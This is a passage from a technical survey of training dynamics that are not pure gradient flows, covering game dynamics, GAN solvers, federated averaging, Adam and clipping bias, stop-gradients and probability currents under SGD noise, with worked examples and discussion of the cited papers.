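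dp₁/dt = p₁(p₃ − p₂), dp₂/dt = p₂(p₁ − p₃), dp₃/dt = p₃(p₂ − p₁)

The growth rates add up to zero, so the product p₁p₂p₃ never changes. The population moves in a closed loop around the point where all three fractions are ⅓, and a small loop takes about 10.9 units of time.

*Reciprocity Separates Gradient Flow from Rotation in Conservative Physical Learning* (Niu, Bi and van Wyk, 2026) uses these periodic orbits to show that the flow has no potential. The argument works for every metric, because a natural gradient flow also lowers its loss whenever the state moves, so it cannot return to where it started. Periodic orbits therefore rule out even discontinuous metrics, which complex eigenvalues at a zero of the flow do not.

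Replicator dynamics do have a potential in some other games. Niu and colleagues give a test for whether the dynamics are a natural gradient flow under the Shahshahani metric, which measures changes relative to the size of each fraction. With three strategies, the test uses two differences, the first strategy's payoff minus the third's and the second's minus the third's, both written as functions of p₁ and p₂. The derivative of the first difference with respect to p₂ must equal the derivative of the second with respect to p₁. In rock–paper–scissors the differences are 1 − 3p₂ and 3p₁ − 1, so the derivatives are −3 and 3, and the test fails.

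### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues split the Jacobian of a game into the symmetric part S and the antisymmetric part A described earlier. If A is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game. If S is zero everywhere, they call the game Hamiltonian, after Hamilton's equations in classical mechanics.

In a Hamiltonian game, the flow conserves ½‖F‖², because this quantity changes at the rate FᵀJF = FᵀSF = 0. Gradient descent on ½‖F‖² would lead to a zero of F, under mild conditions. In other games, it can lead to a point where every player's loss is at a maximum, since F is also zero there.

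Their method, symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), replaces F with

F + λAF

where λ is an adjustable coefficient. The added term is perpendicular to F and vanishes in a potential game, so ordinary gradient descent on one loss stays unchanged. In the xy game, AF is (−x, −y), which points straight at the origin. Computing AF costs about as much as two extra passes of backpropagation.

If ℓ₁ = −(ε/2)x² − xy and ℓ₂ = −(ε/2)y² + xy, with ε small and positive, both players could lower their losses by leaving the origin, but SGA converges there whenever λ exceeds ε. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore choose the sign of λ so that the adjustment changes ‖F‖ in the same direction as F does. Both then shrink ‖F‖ near a stable zero and increase it near an unstable one. They do not analyse zeros where S has eigenvalues of both signs.

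Their first experiment uses the losses ℓ₁ = ½x² + 10xy and ℓ₂ = ½y² − 10xy, which give the planar field with a = 1 and b = 10. Plain steps converged very slowly at η = 0.01, which is below the step-size limit of 0.0198, and diverged at 0.032 and 0.1, which are above it. SGA converged faster at 0.01, also converged at 0.032, and began to overshoot only at 0.1.

These results fit λ = 0.1, which raises the step-size limit to 0.109, but not λ = 1. With λ = 1, the field becomes −101 times the position, which removes the rotation. One step of size 0.01 then cuts the distance to the origin by a factor of 100, but the field is so strong that the step-size limit stays at 0.0198.

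In a second experiment, they trained a GAN on points from 16 normal distributions arranged in a 4 × 4 grid. Both networks had six layers of 384 rectified linear units, and the researchers trained them with RMSProp. With simultaneous gradient descent, the generator covered only some of the 16 clusters and later jumped between them. With SGA, it covered all 16 within 8,000 iterations, and the sign rule made this slightly faster. Consensus optimization, an earlier method that adds a multiple of the gradient of ½‖F‖², did about as well. The researchers chose step sizes by looking at the results, and the problem is a toy one, so the experiment is weak evidence about large GANs.

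### Games in which training cannot settle

SGA has guarantees near suitable zeros of F. Two papers from 2020 show that no comparable guarantee can hold from every starting point.

In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) study methods that minimise a function Φ(x, y) over x and maximise it over y. They assume that F is Lipschitz continuous and bounded, and that it does not point outwards far from the origin. They also assume that the gradient noise has mean zero and bounded variance, and that the step sizes decay, for example as 1/k.

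The extra-gradient method takes a trial step, then moves from the original point using the field at the trial point. On the xy game without noise, it spirals into the origin. But the trial point is at most η‖F‖ away, so the field there differs from F by an amount of order η. As η decays, this difference vanishes, and extra-gradient follows the same flow as simultaneous gradient descent. The same holds for optimistic gradient methods, which reuse the previous gradient to look ahead, and for versions in which the players take turns.

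By the theorem of Benaïm described earlier, every such method then approaches an internally chain transitive set of that flow. Hsieh and colleagues also prove that if a set attracts the flow, a run that starts near it with small enough steps converges to it with probability as close to one as desired. It remains to find a game whose attracting set contains no critical point. Their example is

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴)

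Along the flow, half the squared distance to the origin changes at the rate ε(y² − y⁴). The average of this rate over a circle of radius r is ε(r²/2 − 3r⁴/8), which is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative above it. For small ε, an attracting cycle therefore lies near the circle r² = 4/3. The only critical point is the origin, which repels the flow.

A constant step size η would change the result for extra-gradient. Near the origin, the look-ahead step adds an inward pull of about η/2 against the outward push of ε/2, so extra-gradient can still converge to the origin if η is above about ε. The origin would be the wrong point to converge to, because player 2 is maximising and Φ has a minimum in y there.

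A second example has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle surrounds it and a stable cycle lies further out. A flow that starts outside the unstable cycle cannot reach the solution. Hsieh and colleagues found that Adam and several other adaptive methods also failed on both examples.

Letcher allows any rule that computes the next parameters from the earlier ones, including rules with constant steps and no noise. He calls a rule reasonable if it stops only where every player's gradient is zero and, for suitable settings, almost never converges to a strict maximum, where S is positive definite. He calls it global if, for suitable settings, it converges in every game that meets three conditions:

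- Every player's loss goes to infinity in all directions.
- The losses are analytic.
- J is invertible at every critical point.

Gradient descent on a single loss is both reasonable and global. No rule can be both with two players, because Letcher constructs a two-player game that meets all three conditions and whose only critical point is a strict maximum. Any rule run on this game must diverge to infinite losses, converge to the maximum, stop where some player could still improve, or keep moving forever. A single continuous loss that grows in every direction has a minimum, so its only critical point cannot be a strict maximum.

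His simpler zero-sum game shows the mechanism:

ℓ₁ = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4 = −ℓ₂

If r is the distance to the origin, r²/2 changes at the rate x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴, so r grows when it is between 0 and 1 and shrinks when it is above √2. Between those radii the flow turns about the origin by at least half a radian per unit of time, so it has no rest point there. From any start except the origin, the flow ends up circling in this ring. Letcher proves that simultaneous gradient descent, extra-gradient, SGA and several other methods also stay bounded without converging when their steps are small.

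It follows that in these games, if the iterates of a reasonable rule stay bounded, no continuous function bounded below can decrease at every step. Letcher adds a good solution to the first game by modifying it inside a tiny disc so that the origin becomes a strict minimum. A run whose starting point is drawn from a fixed distribution still fails with probability as close to one as desired.

All these games have two parameters and were built to fail. Both papers leave open whether such cycles occur in GANs.

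### Is crude discretization what destabilises GANs?

In a GAN, the generator turns random noise into images and the discriminator estimates the probability D that an image is real. In the original zero-sum version, the discriminator maximises

E = average of log D on real images + average of log(1 − D) on generated images

and the generator minimises it. In the common non-saturating version, the generator minimises the average of −log D on its own images instead.

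Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations*, argue that the flow of this game is stable and that the instability in training comes from following it with crude discrete steps. At an equilibrium, the off-diagonal blocks of the GAN's Jacobian J are B and −Bᵀ, so they cancel in its symmetric part S. Every eigenvalue of J has a negative real part if three conditions hold: neither player's own Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, at least one of the two Hessians is positive definite, and B has full rank. The flow then converges to the equilibrium from nearby points.

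Rectified linear networks do not meet these conditions exactly, because rescaling adjacent layers leaves the losses unchanged and gives both Hessians zero eigenvalues.

Their two-parameter example has ℓ₁ = 0.05x² − xy and ℓ₂ = xy. Over 200 steps of size 0.2, Euler's method increases the distance to the equilibrium about sevenfold. Heun's method, which averages the field at the start of each step and at the end of a trial step, reduces the distance to about 0.135 of its initial value, as the flow does.

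Qin and colleagues then trained GANs for a million updates with Euler's method, Heun's method and RK4, a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method that evaluates the field four times per step. They used the non-saturating loss. The discriminator's loss also included a penalty on the squared length of the generator's gradient. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional GAN with batches of 64. The score is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real images, so lower is better.

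| Method | Penalty weight | Best FID | Final FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.01 | 19.4 | 19.8 |
| Heun | 0.01 | 18.7 | 18.9 |
| RK4 | 0.01 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| RK4 | 0.001 | 25.1 | 26.9 |
| Adam | 0.1 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| SN-GAN | none | 21.7 | 26.2 |

On ImageNet, RK4 reached a best FID of 26.2, compared with 37.1 for SN-GAN, a standard baseline that limits how sharply the discriminator can vary. RK4 took less than twice as long as standard training.

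More accurate solvers helped, and the RK4 runs hardly deteriorated by the end, unlike those with Adam. But replacing Euler with RK4 improved the best FID by only 1.8, while making the penalty ten times weaker worsened it by 7.4. Euler's method was also unstable at the step size of 0.04 that the other solvers used, so it ran at 0.02 and covered half as much flow time. The penalty changes the game, so the good scores are not evidence that the original flow is stable.

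### What finite steps add to a two-player game

Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, use backward error analysis to find out what the crude steps do. The first correction is still −(η/2)JF. In a zero-sum game with equal step sizes, it changes the two players' losses to

discriminator: −E + (η/4)(‖∇_d E‖² − ‖∇_g E‖²)

generator: E + (η/4)(‖∇_g E‖² − ‖∇_d E‖²)

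where d and g are the parameters of the discriminator and the generator. Each player still has the implicit penalty on its own gradient that a single learner has. The other term rewards each player for making its opponent's gradient longer. In the xy game, this interaction term produces the outward spiral.

If the discriminator updates first and the generator responds to its new parameters, these alternating updates multiply the generator's interaction term in the correction by 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the discriminator's step size divided by the generator's. When ρ exceeds ½, the term changes sign, and both players reduce the discriminator's gradient. The same change hinders training when two halves of one network share a loss. Rosca and colleagues found that alternating updates made such a network less stable on MNIST.

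The experiments tested the theory on zero-sum GANs trained on CIFAR-10, using SGD without momentum, step sizes from 0.001 to 0.05 and five random seeds. They compared the best 10% of runs by Inception Score, which is higher when images are recognisable and varied. Alternating updates did substantially better than simultaneous ones, and worked best when ρ was above ½. RK4 with equal step sizes also beat simultaneous gradient descent.

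Adding (η/4)‖∇_g E‖² to the discriminator's loss and (η/4)‖∇_d E‖² to the generator's cancels only the interaction terms. With this change, simultaneous updates matched RK4 and reached the same peak as Adam, about 7.5, though they needed more iterations and varied more between seeds. Also doubling the players' penalties on their own gradients gave worse results. The gain held over the sweep of step sizes as a whole, but not for every individual choice.

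In a zero-sum game, SGA adds the same two terms with a coefficient of λ/2. Exact cancellation therefore requires λ = η/2. At η = 0.01, λ would be 0.005, far below the usual value of 1.

Both groups found that RK4 improves on simultaneous Euler steps and that a GAN can match Adam's best score without an adaptive optimizer. Their remedies also overlap, because the penalty that Qin and colleagues apply to the discriminator has the same form as the term that cancels the discriminator's interaction term. In a zero-sum game, cancelling the interaction term at Qin and colleagues' Euler step size of 0.02 would require a penalty weight of 0.005, and they used 0.01. The shared form may explain why the gap between Euler and Heun narrowed as they strengthened the penalty.

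Qin and colleagues treat all discretization error as harmful and try to remove it, while Rosca and colleagues remove only the interaction terms and keep each player's penalty on its own gradient. The effect of discretization error depends on the loss. With the non-saturating loss, Rosca and colleagues found little difference between simultaneous and alternating updates.

That version is not zero-sum. Rosca and Deisenroth (2023) note in *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* that the interaction terms in a general game may not be the gradient of any modified loss. They recover a modified loss for each step by holding the opponent's gradient at its value from the start of the step, but do not test it in training.

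More accurate integration also cannot help where the flow itself cycles, as in the games of Hsieh and colleagues and of Letcher, because even an exact solver would follow the cycle forever.

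## Rules that alter the gradient of a single loss

Even with one learner and one loss, the update may not be a gradient, because many training methods change the gradient before using it. Some of these changes are harmless and others are not, depending on whether the update still lowers some useful function and has the intended resting points.

### Several local steps

Two GD steps from θ pass through θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), and together they move the parameters by −η times ∇L(θ) + ∇L(θ′). By the chain rule, the Jacobian of this sum is

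H(θ) + H(θ′) − ηH(θ′)H(θ)

The first two terms are symmetric, but the product is symmetric only if the two Hessians commute. The sum is therefore generally not the gradient of any function. This does no harm for a single learner, because both moves are still ordinary GD steps. With a small enough η, each step lowers L, and training stops only at critical points of L.

The missing potential can matter in federated averaging, where the server averages the moves of clients with different losses. If each client's combined move has a potential, so does the average. Charles and Rush show that three kinds of client loss keep a potential for any number of local steps:

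- **Quadratic losses**, whose Hessian is the same everywhere.
- **Separable losses**, which are sums of functions of one parameter each, so their Hessians are diagonal.
- **Losses of linear models whose feature vectors are orthogonal**, including logistic regression. Their Hessians all share the same eigenvectors.

A convex loss does not guarantee that the update has a potential. Charles and Rush use the convex loss eˣ + eˣ⁺ʸ as a counterexample for repeated gradient maps, and it also works for GD steps. Its feature vectors, (1, 0) and (1, 1), are not orthogonal, and its Hessians before and after a step never commute. The update for either term alone has a potential, so the server's update has one if two clients hold one term each, but not if a single client holds both.

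Even when the update has a potential, training can converge to a point that does not minimize the average loss. Suppose one client has the loss ½θ² and another has 4.5(θ − 1)². The average loss has its minimum at θ = 0.9. With η = 0.1 and one local step per round, the server converges to 0.9, but with ten local steps it converges to 0.61. The client with the steeper loss almost reaches its own minimum in the first two steps, so the later steps mainly move the other client towards 0, which lowers the average of the two clients' parameters.

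Conversely, the server can converge without a potential. If every client's curvature lies between α and β, with α positive, a local step of size 2/(α + β) multiplies the distance between any two points by at most (β − α)/(β + α). Averaging the clients preserves this contraction, so the distance to a single limit falls every round. Charles and Rush credit Malinovskiy and colleagues with this result. The limit minimises the average loss if all clients share a minimum, but usually not otherwise. The circular runs described earlier come from non-convex client losses, and no function can fall steadily along them.

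### Adaptive step sizes and memory

Adaptive optimizers multiply each component of the gradient by its own positive factor pᵢ, which may depend on θ. Take L = ½(x² + y²) with factors 1 and 1 + x². The update field is (−x, −(1 + x²)y), and the off-diagonal entries of its Jacobian are 0 and −2xy, so it has no potential. Along the flow of any such field, however,

dL/dt = −Σᵢ pᵢ(∂L/∂θᵢ)²

Multiplying each coordinate of the gradient by a positive factor gives natural gradient descent with a diagonal metric. The loss L still falls, and the field is zero only at critical points of L. The scaling is harmless as long as the factors do not shrink towards zero during the run.

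Adam also has memory. With time counted in steps and g = ∇L, a continuous version for full batches is

dmᵢ/dt = (1 − μ)(gᵢ − mᵢ)

dqᵢ/dt = (1 − ν)(gᵢ² − qᵢ)

dθᵢ/dt = −ηmᵢ/√qᵢ

The velocity depends on past gradients, so the field lives in the joint space of θ, m and q. The loss can rise while m still points in an old direction, but a different function decreases:

E = L + η/(2(1 − μ)) Σᵢ mᵢ²/√qᵢ

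The second term resembles the kinetic energy of a moving object. Differentiating E gives

dE/dt ≤ −η[1 − (1 − ν)/(4(1 − μ))] Σᵢ mᵢ²/√qᵢ

With μ = 0.9 and ν = 0.999, the bracket is 0.9975, so E never increases.

Several papers prove convergence for continuous-time versions of Adam. *Generalized AdaGrad (G-AdaGrad) and Adam* (2021) shows that the gradient goes to zero if the average of squared gradients decays more slowly than the average of gradients. *Modeling AdaGrad, RMSProp, and Adam with Integro-Differential Equations* (2024) uses a Lyapunov function to show that the path approaches the set of critical points. *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018) shows that the path converges to a single critical point under a Łojasiewicz-type condition. In these models, the resting points of full-batch Adam are therefore critical points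 of the loss, as intended.

### Where minibatch Adam comes to rest

Minibatches can move the resting points. If μ and ν stay fixed while the step size shrinks, the parameters hardly move during the thousand or so steps that Adam's running averages cover. The average update at θ is then proportional to −E[mᵢ/√qᵢ], where the same random minibatches determine both m and q. A batch with an unusually large gradient also enlarges the denominator, which reduces its influence.

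*Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) calls this average the Adam vector field and proves that Adam converges to the field's zeros, which are typically not critical points of the loss.

For example, suppose Adam fits a single number θ to the data −3, 1, 1 and 1 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, 0, where the four gradients are 3, −1, −1 and −1. Adam gives the 3 slightly too little weight, so θ moves slightly towards 1. With one example per batch and μ = 0.9, θ settles near 0.001 for ν = 0.999 and near 0.03 for ν = 0.95. The average update still has a potential because there is only one parameter, but the minimum of that potential is slightly above 0.

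Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, prove that Adam can fail to converge to the minimum even on very simple problems. Their data take two values, and the loss is the squared distance from θ to a data point. With suitably decaying step sizes, Adam converges to the minimum for every batch size only if the two values are equally likely, while SGD converges either way. They also cite the earlier paper that introduced AMSGrad, a variant of Adam. For any μ and ν with μ² < ν, that paper constructs a convex problem on which Adam does not converge to the optimum.

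The bias is usually small. For strongly convex losses, Dereich and colleagues show that if Adam stays bounded, its typical distance from the minimum is at most a bias term, a constant times (1 − ν)/B, plus an ordinary noise term, another constant times √η, where B is the batch size and η is the step size. If both constants are 1, B = 32 and ν = 0.95, the bias term is the larger one only when η is below about 1/400,000. Most of the final step sizes they list for language models are larger than that.

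### Clipped gradients

Clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold c to length c. Clipping the full gradient changes only the speed of the flow, so the loss still falls and the stationary points don't change.

Private training clips each example's gradient before averaging, to limit how much the model can reveal about any one example. This can move the resting point much further than Adam does. In the example above, the gradients at the minimum are 3, −1, −1 and −1, which average to zero. Clipped at 1, they become 1, −1, −1 and −1, which average to −0.5, so θ moves away from the minimum. It comes to rest at ⅔, where the clipped gradients are 1, −⅓, −⅓ and −⅓, which average to zero.

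For some models, the clipped update is still the gradient of a function. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) considers convex losses that depend on the parameters only through a score θ · x. Each example's gradient then lies along x, so clipping only caps the slope of the loss. The clipped update is therefore the gradient of a modified loss, in which straight lines replace the steep parts. The modified loss is convex, but its minimizer can be a poor solution for the original loss. In one logistic regression problem with a clipping threshold below ¼, the excess loss stays above a fixed level however many examples there are.

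The same paper proves that with three or more classes, the clipped gradient is not the gradient of any function in any region where clipping is active. Clipping multiplies ∇L by c/‖∇L‖, and a rescaled gradient is a gradient only if the factor is constant wherever L is constant. Suppose a linear classifier gives the correct class a probability of ½, so the loss is log 2. The length of the gradient is 0.71‖x‖ if one wrong class has all the remaining probability, but 0.61‖x‖ if two wrong classes share it equally, so the factor is not constant. Clipping the part for each class separately does not produce the gradient of a function either.

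The bias comes from how clipping weights the examples, not from the missing potential. For a single example, clipping only rescales the gradient, so that example's loss still falls. With several examples, clipping gives them different weights, and the average loss can rise, as it does in the one-parameter example when the parameter moves from 0 to ⅔. If the examples' losses are convex and share a minimum, the flow never moves farther from that minimum, whatever the positive weights, and it stops only where every example's loss is at its minimum.

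Symmetric gradients also avoid the bias, because clipped gradients of equal length and opposite direction still cancel. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, bound the bias by how far the gradient distribution is from a symmetric one. The gradients in their training runs were roughly symmetric, which may explain why private training often works. When gradients are not symmetric, they propose adding perturbations to correct the bias.

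Ordinary SGD usually clips the minibatch gradient instead. Lobanov and Koloskova (2026), in *Avoiding Bias in Clipped SGD for Overparameterized Models under Generalized Smoothness*, bound the gradient that remains after a long run by a constant times

σ/√B + σ²/(cB)

where σ² is the part of the noise that can persist when the full gradient is zero. If σ = 0, as it can be when a model fits every example, the bias disappears for large enough batches. Their theorem requires a batch size of at least 72(ρ − 1), where ρ is an upper limit on the average squared length of an example's gradient relative to that of the full gradient. For ρ = 10, that means 648 examples.

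### Gradient surgery

An auxiliary task can help a network learn useful features, but its gradient may conflict with that of the main task. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) add the auxiliary gradient only when it makes an acute angle with the main one. One version of the rule also scales the auxiliary gradient by the cosine of that angle.

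One argument that the resulting field has no potential compares the work along two paths from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The main loss is aθ₁. The auxiliary loss is also aθ₁ on the square where θ₁ is between 1 and 2 and θ₂ is between 0 and 1, and zero elsewhere. The work is 2a along the path that goes up and then right, which avoids the square, and 3a along the path that goes right and then up, which follows the square's lower edge.

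The conclusion is correct, but this example does not isolate its cause. The auxiliary loss jumps at the edges of the square, and the integrals leave out those jumps. Simply adding the two gradients everywhere would also give 2a and 3a.

Switching can keep an update from being a gradient even when both losses are smooth. Suppose the main loss is x and the auxiliary loss is ½x² + y. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (x, 1), so the rule uses the auxiliary gradient only where x is positive. Around the rectangle with corners (−1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1), taken in that order, the switched auxiliary gradient does work of ½, 1, −½ and 0 along the four sides, for a total of 1. The main gradient adds zero around the loop, so the combined update is not the gradient of any function. Without the switch, the total would be zero.

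The lack of a potential does not harm the main task, because the auxiliary gradient never opposes the main one. Along the flow, the main loss therefore falls at least as fast as it would under the main gradient alone. If the rule ignores the auxiliary gradient where the main gradient is zero, the resting points are exactly the critical points of the main loss. Du and colleagues state that the method converges to a local minimum if the steps are small enough, but their proof shows only that the limit is a critical point, which could be a saddle.

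In one of their tests, the main loss is x² + y², and the added field cancels its gradient, leaving the circulating field (−y, x)/(x² + y²) from the first section. Training with plain addition went round in circles, while their rule converged. They also trained an image classifier on pairs of tasks. When the tasks were unrelated, such as recognising traffic lights and rock pythons, the rule eventually matched training on the main task alone. But it began to block the harmful gradients only after about 15,000 steps, perhaps because minibatch noise makes the angle hard to measure.

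### Stop-gradients

A stop-gradient treats part of an expression as a constant during differentiation, as TD learning does with its target. Goldstein and colleagues train image generators to jump along the path from noise to an image. Their intended loss contains the path's true velocity, which is unknown, so they substitute the network's own estimate and hold it constant.

They show that the update has no potential with an example that has two parameters and a fixed velocity d:

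(2θ₁θ₂(2d − θ₂), 0)

The derivative of the first component with respect to θ₂ is 4θ₁(d − θ₂), but the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁ is zero, so the update is not the gradient of any loss. Goldstein and colleagues instead rely on their proof, mentioned earlier, that the stationary points are the intended ones. For jumps of zero length, their expression reduces to ordinary regression on the velocity, so a wrong velocity estimate always produces a non-zero update. Once the estimate is right, the update matches the gradient of the intended loss.

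However, there is no known function that decreases during training. The theorem also concerns the function that the network computes, and a finite network's parameters could stop changing at a different solution. In tests on CIFAR-10, the method had the best FID with ten sampling steps, 4.00 compared with 4.08 for the next best. With a single step, its FID was 37.3, much worse than the 8.7 of Meanflow, whose updates have no such proof in that paper.

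Self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled data, use stop-gradients to avoid a trivial solution called collapse. BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent) distorts an image in two ways. A network takes one version and predicts the output that a slowly updated copy of itself gives for the other. The stop-gradient holds the copy's output constant when computing the gradient. A collapsed network gives the same output for every image, so it predicts perfectly but learns nothing.

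A two-parameter model shows what the stop-gradient changes. Let each "image" be a random number with variance 1, and let each distortion add noise with variance 0.25. The network multiplies its input by w, a predictor multiplies the result by p, and the copy always has the current value of w. If one differentiates the whole squared error, the flow for w is

dw/dt = −w(1.25p² − 2p + 1.25)

The bracket is never below 0.45, so w always shrinks to zero and the network collapses. Holding the copy's output constant gives

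dp/dt = w²(1 − 1.25p), dw/dt = pw(1 − 1.25p)

The cross-derivatives differ by w, so this field is not the gradient of any function. Starting from p = w = 1, the flow stops at p = w = 0.8 without collapsing, but starting from p = 1 and w = 0.5, it still collapses. Both useful and collapsed solutions are resting points. The function (p − 0.8)² never increases along the flow, but it does not measure whether the network has learned anything.

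### Learning in physical networks

Equilibrium propagation is a way to train physical networks, such as electrical circuits, without backpropagation. The network's state moves under a force until it settles, and the settled state gives the output. A weak nudge then pushes the output towards its target, a second nudge pushes it away, and the difference between the two new settled states determines the parameter update. If the force is the negative gradient of an energy, this update approaches the exact gradient of the output's cost as the nudges become weaker.

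Here the field that may lack a potential is the force on the network's state x, not the parameter update. If J is the Jacobian of the force and ∇C is the gradient of the cost with respect to x, the exact gradient requires (Jᵀ)⁻¹∇C, but the nudges give J⁻¹∇C. Scurria, Vanden Abeele and colleagues (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* that when J is purely antisymmetric, an older method called Vector Field therefore gives the wrong sign and raises the cost.

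Learning can go wrong well before J becomes purely antisymmetric, the limit at which the network might never settle. Suppose the force on two units has the Jacobian of the planar field, and each unit has one adjustable constant force. The network settles for any positive a. The Vector Field update makes an angle of 2 arctan(|b|/a) with the direction of steepest descent, so the cost C falls only if |b| < a. At |b| = a the update is perpendicular to the gradient, and when |b| > a it raises the cost. The update is zero only where ∇C is zero, so training has the intended resting points, but it moves away from them when |b| > a.

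Scurria and colleagues correct this by adding a force −2A(x − x₀) during the nudges, where A is the antisymmetric part of J and x₀ is the original settled state. The extra force turns J into Jᵀ near x₀, so small nudges give the exact gradient and training lowers the loss again. Their method outperformed Vector Field on image datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The difference was especially clear in feedforward networks, where a nudge at the output cannot reach earlier layers and Vector Field trains only the last one. The correction supplies the missing backward connections, which a physical device would have to contain.

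## Circulation produced by uneven gradient noise

SGD's average update is an exact gradient, but its noise can make the parameters circulate. This effect is hard to see in a single run, so we need an equation for the distribution of the parameters across many runs.

### The probability current

Write the standard SDE for SGD as

dX = −∇L(X) dt + (2D(X))^(1/2) dW

where D, the diffusion matrix, is ηΣ/2 and Σ is again the covariance of the minibatch gradient. Imagine a very large number of runs, and let p(θ, t) be their density at θ at time t. The Fokker–Planck equation describes how p changes:

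∂p/∂t = −∇·j, with j = −p∇L − ∇·(Dp)

The vector j is the probability current, the net flow of runs through each point. Its first term carries runs downhill, and its second spreads them out. The divergence ∇·j is the net outflow from a point.

The density is stationary when ∇·j = 0 everywhere. The simplest case is j = 0, which physicists call detailed balance. Between any two regions, as many runs then cross one way as the other. But j can also be non-zero if inflow and outflow balance at every point, as when water circulates in a basin without changing its level.

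### When the current vanishes

Near a minimum at the origin, take the loss to be quadratic and the noise constant:

dX = −HX dt + (2D)^(1/2) dW

If H is positive definite, the stationary density is Gaussian, and its covariance C solves HC + CH = 2D. Substituting this density into the formula for the current gives

j = −RC⁻¹θ p, with R = ½(HC − CH)

The matrix R is antisymmetric, so the current runs along the surfaces of constant density. It vanishes only if HC = CH, in which case D = HC and D commutes with H. Conversely, if H and D commute, then C = H⁻¹D solves the covariance equation and commutes with H. The stationary current therefore vanishes exactly when HD = DH, that is, when the curvature and noise matrices share a full set of eigenvectors.

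For example, let H have rows (1, 0) and (0, 3), and let D have rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Then C has rows (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.333), and R has rows (0, −0.25) and (0.25, 0). During a run, the line from the minimum to the parameters sweeps out a net clockwise area of 0.25 per unit of time. The current takes 13.1 units of time to complete one loop.

The circulation would be hard to see in a plot of one run. The average update shrinks displacements at rates of 1 and 3, so new noise replaces most of the old displacement long before a turn is complete. Over three units of time, the logarithm of the ratio of a path's probability to that of its reverse averages only 1. Halving the step size η halves the area swept per unit of time but leaves the time per turn unchanged.

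### A potential that differs from the loss

Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles*, build a general theory on this current. Let T = η/(2B), where B is the batch size, and let pₛ be the stationary density. They define a potential Φ = −T log pₛ and prove that the Fokker–Planck equation steadily lowers

E[Φ] − T × entropy(p)

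until p equals pₛ, where the average is over p. The first term favours places where Φ is low, and the second favours a spread-out distribution. Variational inference, a method for approximating probability distributions, minimises expressions of this form.

Up to a constant, the expression is T times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from pₛ, so its minimum is at pₛ by the definition of Φ. The substance of the theory is how Φ differs from the training loss. Chaudhari and Soatto state that Φ and the loss are equal, apart from scale, if and only if the noise is isotropic, meaning that D is a constant multiple of the identity matrix. This agrees with the linear case, where the curvature of Φ is TC⁻¹, which is proportional to H only if D is proportional to the identity.

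The "only if" part can fail when the noise varies from place to place. With one parameter, a diffusion of 1 + exp(L) gives the same stationary density, exp(−L), as a constant diffusion of 1.

The commuting condition also contradicts their statement that non-isotropic noise always produces a current. If D is proportional to H, the current is zero, but the noise still changes the potential. C is then a multiple of the identity, so Φ is a round bowl even when the loss is a narrow valley.

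### Evidence for cycles

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the gradient noise of small image classifiers (up to about 27,000 weights) on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank of the noise covariance was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights. The noise is therefore far from isotropic, which is good evidence that Φ differs from the loss. Low rank can also speed up circulation. If the off-diagonal entries of D in the example were 1, the noise would have rank one and a turn would take 3.6 units of time. But whether the noise covariance commutes with the Hessian cannot be inferred from its rank.

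To look for cycles, they trained a small fully connected network on reduced MNIST images for 100,000 epochs and saved the weights after each one. The changes in the weights had more low-frequency content than independent random steps would, and the weights stayed correlated over long times. They take this as a sign of periodic motion.

Other explanations fit too. Even without any current, correlations along a direction of curvature λ decay as exp(−λt), so they last a long time in a nearly flat direction. Slow drift also adds low frequencies, and training may not have been stationary, since the full gradient's length fell by about a factor of three during the run. The analysis also treats each weight separately, whereas circulation involves at least two. In the linear model, a single weight's record has the same statistics forwards and backwards even when pairs of weights circulate.

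Their example of a limit cycle has the potential

Φ = ¼(x² − 1)² + ½y²

with minima at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and a saddle at the origin. They add a rotating field to −∇Φ, chosen so that the stationary density stays exp(−Φ). When the rotation is strong, the paths circle the saddle.

The noise in this example is isotropic, however, and the rotation is in the average update. The added field does non-zero work around any circle centred on the origin, so the update is not the gradient of any loss. The example shows deterministic rotation of the kind discussed earlier, not that uneven noise can create a limit cycle from a true gradient. The minima are also shallow compared with the noise, since the density at the saddle is 78% of that at the minima.

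### What the theory assumes

The theory assumes that exactly one stationary distribution exists. But the noise vanishes wherever a network fits every example exactly, so a distribution concentrated at any one perfect fit is stationary. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, write that almost nothing is known about Fokker–Planck equations of this type when the loss is not convex.

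One can test a run for stationarity. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (2019) derives relations that hold exactly in any stationary state. For plain SGD, the average squared length of θ must stay the same after a step, which requires

E[θ · ∇L] = (η/2) E[‖g‖²]

where g is the minibatch gradient. A clear mismatch shows that the run has not settled.

The theory also requires the SDE to be accurate, which is uncertain at practical step sizes. Its conclusion that the most likely paths are closed loops relies on the assumption that the velocity of the current, j/p, has zero divergence, but zero divergence does not guarantee closed loops in more than two dimensions. For example, if one pair of parameters rotates at rate 1 and another at rate √2, the divergence is zero but the combined path never closes.

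### Later measurements

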